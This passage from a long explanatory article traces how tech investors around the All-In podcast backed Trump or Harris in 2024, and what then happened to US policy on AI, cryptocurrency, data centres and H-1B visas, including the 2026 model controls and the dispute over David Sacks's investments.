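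Andreessen also said that he and Horowitz had warned officials that regulating the technology itself, rather than its uses, could end in a ban on kinds of mathematics. According to him, someone at the White House replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear age and could do it again. Andreessen said he was quoting word for word, but he did not name the official. The historical claim is partly right, because a 1946 law made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But physicists went on publishing most of their work, and nothing in Biden's order restricted the publication of research.

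Even for Andreessen, the "final straw" was a tax proposal rather than AI policy. Biden had proposed a 25 percent tax on people worth more than $100 million that would reach unrealised gains, the rise in value of assets they had not sold. Andreessen argued that founders whose companies had risen in value on paper would have to sell shares every year to pay the tax in cash, and that venture capital would end. The Treasury's plan partly addressed this problem by letting people with most of their wealth in hard-to-sell assets put off the tax on those assets in return for an extra charge later. The tax would still have made founding a company less rewarding, but it would not have forced the yearly sales Andreessen described. It also needed approval from Congress, which had shown no sign of passing it.

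The two investors had a stronger case on cryptocurrency. They complained that Biden had vetoed a measure to make it easier for banks to hold customers' digital assets, even though Senate Democrats including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had voted for it. They did not mention, as Fortune did, that the collapse of FTX and the run on Silicon Valley Bank, in which venture capital firms played a leading part, had helped bring about the closer scrutiny.

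Sacks welcomed them on X with the words "Come on in, the water's warm" and a list of 17 Trump supporters from technology and finance, including Musk and Thiel. Their support looked like the "preference cascade" he had predicted before the fundraiser, but investors who wanted to be on good terms with the next president also had strong reasons to back Trump publicly in mid-July, whether or not their friends had done so first. Biden had done so badly in a debate on June 27 that many Democrats wanted him to withdraw. Trump had survived an assassination attempt that week, and Musk had endorsed him within an hour of the shooting.

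### The investors for Harris

Biden left the race on July 21, and Vice President Kamala Harris took his place. Within days Leslie Feinzaig, who runs a venture capital firm, started a group called VCs for Kamala. As many as 600 people joined its online fundraiser on August 7. They gave about $150,000, a third of it from the veteran investor Ron Conway (Garfinkle, 2024, *The VCs for Kamala Zoom fundraiser highlights just how quickly this election*). That was the price of three tickets to the reception at Sacks's house. The comparison reflects differences between the two events more than opinion in the industry, since anyone could join the call for free.

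Reid Hoffman made the economic case for Harris. He said investors who worried about "little corner cases in crypto, taxation, or regulation" were missing the importance of a stable and unifying government at home and abroad, which made Harris "the business candidate". Hoffman had himself criticised Biden's policy on mergers, but he argued that a start-up can adapt to a reporting rule or an unfriendly regulator more easily than to a president who refuses to accept an election result. Other speakers had different concerns. Tiffany Dufu, who founded a company for women's careers, spoke about abortion rights.

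But a lawsuit from the Securities and Exchange Commission was a real concern for someone whose whole portfolio was in cryptocurrency. Harris seemed to recognise this. In September she told donors in New York that she would encourage technologies such as AI and digital assets while protecting consumers and investors, but she gave few details. In early October Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would make a large donation in support of Harris, whom they had known for years. He still thought Biden's technology policy was destructive, and the firm did not withdraw its case for Trump.

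### The four hosts in November

Sacks and Palihapitiya supported Trump through the election on November 5, which he won. Calacanis and Friedberg never endorsed him. Calacanis kept raising January 6 with his co-hosts, while Friedberg still worried most about federal spending and trusted neither party on it.

Their views on AI rules do not match these choices. Friedberg had opposed an AI regulator in April 2023 and criticised Biden's order that autumn, but he did not endorse Trump. Palihapitiya had wanted the regulator, yet he raised money for Trump, who promised to repeal even the reporting rules. Sacks was the only one whose hostility to AI regulation and support for Trump went together from the start, and he had hardly mentioned AI regulation when he made the case for Trump.

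## After the election: what became of the promises on technology and AI

On December 5, 2024, Trump named Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a new part-time post. Sacks had campaigned mainly on Ukraine, the border and the economy, but his job was to deliver what others in the tech industry had wanted from Trump. He later said that he had not expected to enter government before Trump came on All-In. If that is true, he did not have such a job in mind when he held the fundraiser.

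### Biden's AI order and its replacement

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, as the Republican platform had promised. This had little immediate effect on developers' duties, because the Commerce Department had never finished its permanent reporting rules. Three days later, Trump asked his advisers for an AI plan of his own. Sacks wrote it with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*.

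The AI Action Plan came out on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommendations in 28 pages. It proposed loosening federal and state rules that held back AI, building more data centres and power supply, and exporting American technology to approved countries while limiting China's access. It also called for the government to use only language models free of ideological bias on subjects such as climate change and diversity. Republicans had accused Biden of using federal agencies to push political ideas into AI, and this recommendation gave Trump's agencies some similar influence, though only over companies that sold to the government.

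All-In hosted the launch in Washington together with Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Sacks and his co-hosts went through the plan on stage and interviewed Vance, other officials and executives including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. The audience gave Vance a standing ovation. Friedberg told them that AI was "not destroying jobs" and blamed the media for saying otherwise. The hosts had interviewed a politician about his own policies a year earlier, but this time they were presenting a policy that Sacks had helped to write.

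State laws were harder to remove. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered "onerous". The states had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of them about deepfakes or making companies disclose how their systems work, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks had pushed for the order several times before Trump agreed. He argued that the country needed a single national framework, and Andreessen said that 50 sets of rules would kill start-ups. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but Congress had not passed one. If the Justice Department won in court before Congress acted, state rules would be removed with no national ones to replace them.

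### The controls of 2026

The government's approach changed in May 2026, when a highly capable Anthropic model called Mythos alarmed the White House. Officials considered reviewing the most advanced models for 90 days before release. George Packer, who wrote The Atlantic's hostile profile of Sacks, said that month on Fresh Air's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026) that the White House was considering making companies share their safety tests with the government. Biden had imposed the same requirement, and Trump and Sacks had removed it.

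Sacks had left his White House post by then, but he still had some success in resisting the plan. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that he and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI and would let China catch up, and that Trump weakened the proposal. The order Trump signed in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

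On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these steps amounted to licensing in practice.

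Biden's reporting rules had never gone that far. Andreessen and Horowitz had feared licensing, and something close to it arrived under Trump, whom they had endorsed, after he had repealed Biden's rules. Trump's officials could reply that the models of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2024 and that the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. But a company planning a release would probably prefer Biden's order, because its requirements were clear in advance. The Trump administration promised a voluntary system in its 2026 order, then used a different law to take models off the market.

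### Cryptocurrency, electricity and visas

The cryptocurrency industry got much more of what it had asked for. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every token with a dollar, short-term government debt or a similarly safe asset. Many Democrats voted for the law. Packer said the industry wanted it because it made clear what companies were allowed to do. Critics fear that a large stablecoin failure could now spread to ordinary banks and force the government to step in. They also think the law does too little against fraud.

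The act did not settle the older argument over which other tokens are securities. According to Unlock Blockchain, several important cryptocurrency measures were unfinished when Sacks left the White House. But the government had kept its main promise to the industry. Trump also had a personal interest. Packer cited estimates that Trump's cryptocurrency wealth had grown on paper by at least $7.5 billion since 2024.

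Investors who wanted easier mergers got less than they had hoped for. In February 2025, Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, announced that he would keep the stricter merger guidelines written under Lina Khan.

Trump acted on what he said he had learned about electricity at Sacks's house. On the day the Action Plan was released, he signed an order to speed up federal permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. But state and local authorities approve most of the buildings and many of the power lines, and by September 2026 Trump was criticising states for refusing permits. His government had also made the power shortage slightly worse in August 2025 by stopping work on a nearly finished wind farm off Rhode Island. A judge let construction resume a month later.

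Immigration policy moved in the opposite direction from what Trump had told the hosts. On September 19, 2025, he imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions, initially for one year. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars in fees. The charge is hardest on the small companies that the hosts invest in. A start-up hiring five engineers from abroad would owe $500,000 on top of their salaries.

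The immigration service said in October 2025 that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who changed from another status, such as a student visa. Most foreign graduates of American colleges, to whom Trump had promised automatic green cards, could therefore avoid it, but they still faced the H-1B lottery and the long wait for permanent residence. Trump had also told Sacks he would expand the H-1B programme, which is hard to reconcile with a six-figure fee.

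### The dispute over Sacks's investments

Sacks kept his job at Craft Ventures while he worked for Trump. As a "special government employee", a status for people who serve no more than 130 days in any 365, he did not need Senate confirmation and was exempt from some of the disclosure rules for full-time officials. According to reports cited in a Senate Banking Committee letter to the government's ethics office, Trump's team reduced the role because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or work full time. He planned to spend half his time in Washington, which in a normal working year is about 130 days, almost exactly the limit. Senator Warren's office (2025) noted that any day with more than trivial work counts toward the limit. Sacks left the White House in March 2026, saying he had reached the limit.

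American law makes it a crime for officials, including part-time ones, to take a substantial part in government decisions that affect their own finances. The White House can waive the rule when it judges an official's financial interest too small to influence their work. Its lawyer gave Sacks a waiver in a memo of March 5, 2025, quoted by The Lever, for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". That covers rules for the whole industry but not, for example, a contract with one company. A second waiver dealt with AI.

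Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had first sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, including Bitcoin and shares in Coinbase. At least $85 million of that was Sacks's own. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's company xAI, so he gave up any gains his policies might bring to the investments he sold.

*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, counted 708 technology investments that Sacks had kept, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, and concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit". The advocacy group Public Citizen called on him to resign. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers", which she compared to "a presidential pardon in advance".

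Sacks answered on All-In, which he still co-hosted while in office. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. That approval is less reassuring because Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director in February 2025, a month before the first waiver. Sacks also hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times, which stood by its reporting.

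The count of 449 makes the problem look more precise than it is. Nearly every software start-up in 2025 advertised some use of AI, and a policy that helps Nvidia may do nothing for a small payroll company. But an investor with stakes across an industry can gain from a friendly policy without favouring any one firm, and the waivers allowed Sacks to work on industry-wide policy. BitGo, a cryptocurrency platform, is a more concrete case. The Revolving Door Project's critical profile, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), lists it among Craft's investments and dates Craft's exit to 2026. Craft therefore still held a stake when the stablecoin law passed, though that doesn't show that Sacks supported the law for BitGo's sake.

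Some of Sacks's defenders accept that he has a conflict of interest but think it is justified. In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Shontell (2025) argued that a man worth an estimated $2 billion was unlikely to have taken an unpaid job to enrich himself, and that the country needed advisers who understood AI. Sacks told her that Washington had too many think-tank intellectuals with little experience of the technology industry. Expertise is a good reason to consult an investor but a weaker reason to let him direct policy while he keeps his investments, because the government could get the same advice without giving him the office.

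Packer also makes a wider charge that does not depend on Sacks's private accounts. After leaving the White House, Sacks became co-chair of PCAST, the president's panel of science and technology advisers. Its members include Huang, Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Friedberg. Packer said that only about one of its 15 members was an academic scientist. He called this "institutional corruption", even if it was legal, because a public body now served private interests. The membership supports his complaint about whose views the president hears, but it doesn't show that the members' advice was wrong or that Friedberg joined to help his companies.

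In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Trump's own government had privately researched whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, according to Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*. The inquiry is not a finding against Sacks, but it makes the issue harder to dismiss as an invention of hostile newspapers.

### The 2026 summit and the new AI czar

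The argument over AI safety intensified sharply that month. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". All-In spent much of its next episode portraying the alarm as an organised "doomer" campaign. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk then backed him.

Two days later, Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump called, and he put the president on speaker. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Huang said predictions that AI would end the world were "not grounded in science", but praised Coxon's courage and said companies should pause or slow down if they felt they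 were losing control.

Trump also suggested that political opponents or China might be behind the warnings, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). That explanation fits badly with the people who had just called for a slowdown. Musk had helped pay for Trump's campaign, and Amodei and Altman run companies that earn their money from AI. Nvidia had an obvious interest in opposing a slowdown, and its shares fell 3.4 percent that day as investors worried that AI spending would slow.

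The following weekend Trump announced an "AI Force" and invited people with high IQs to apply to be its czar. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) named Palihapitiya among the possible candidates and noted that private investments could be an obstacle for people from the industry. He would have been a surprising choice to lead a campaign against doomers, since he had called for an AI regulator in 2023. On October 4 Trump gave the post to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton also opposed a pause, but called the technology a "national security issue", according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

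On social media, Sacks told the technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. NPR took this as support for a slowdown, but it reads more like a taunt, and Curi reported that Sacks was still urging Trump to regulate lightly. Calacanis was the only host who regularly criticised the president, but his complaints were about Iran and inflation. He largely agreed with the other hosts about how revolutionary AI was.

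Basu reported that people inside the AI laboratories feared Trump's closeness to All-In would make any warning about catastrophic risk sound like opposition to the president. They had some reason to worry, because Trump had called the warnings a hoax at the podcast's conference, and Sacks had given his blessing to a campaign operation of more than $100 million that aimed to punish candidates who favoured tougher rules.

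Views on AI did not yet divide neatly along party lines. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon wanted the laboratories to stop pursuing superintelligence until people understood the risks better. In Congress, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren had jointly backed a measure to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced AI chips. Sacks and Trump helped defeat it. Even Trump's government was inconsistent. Two weeks after the call to the summit, he announced that several AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement to have their work reviewed internally and by outsiders.
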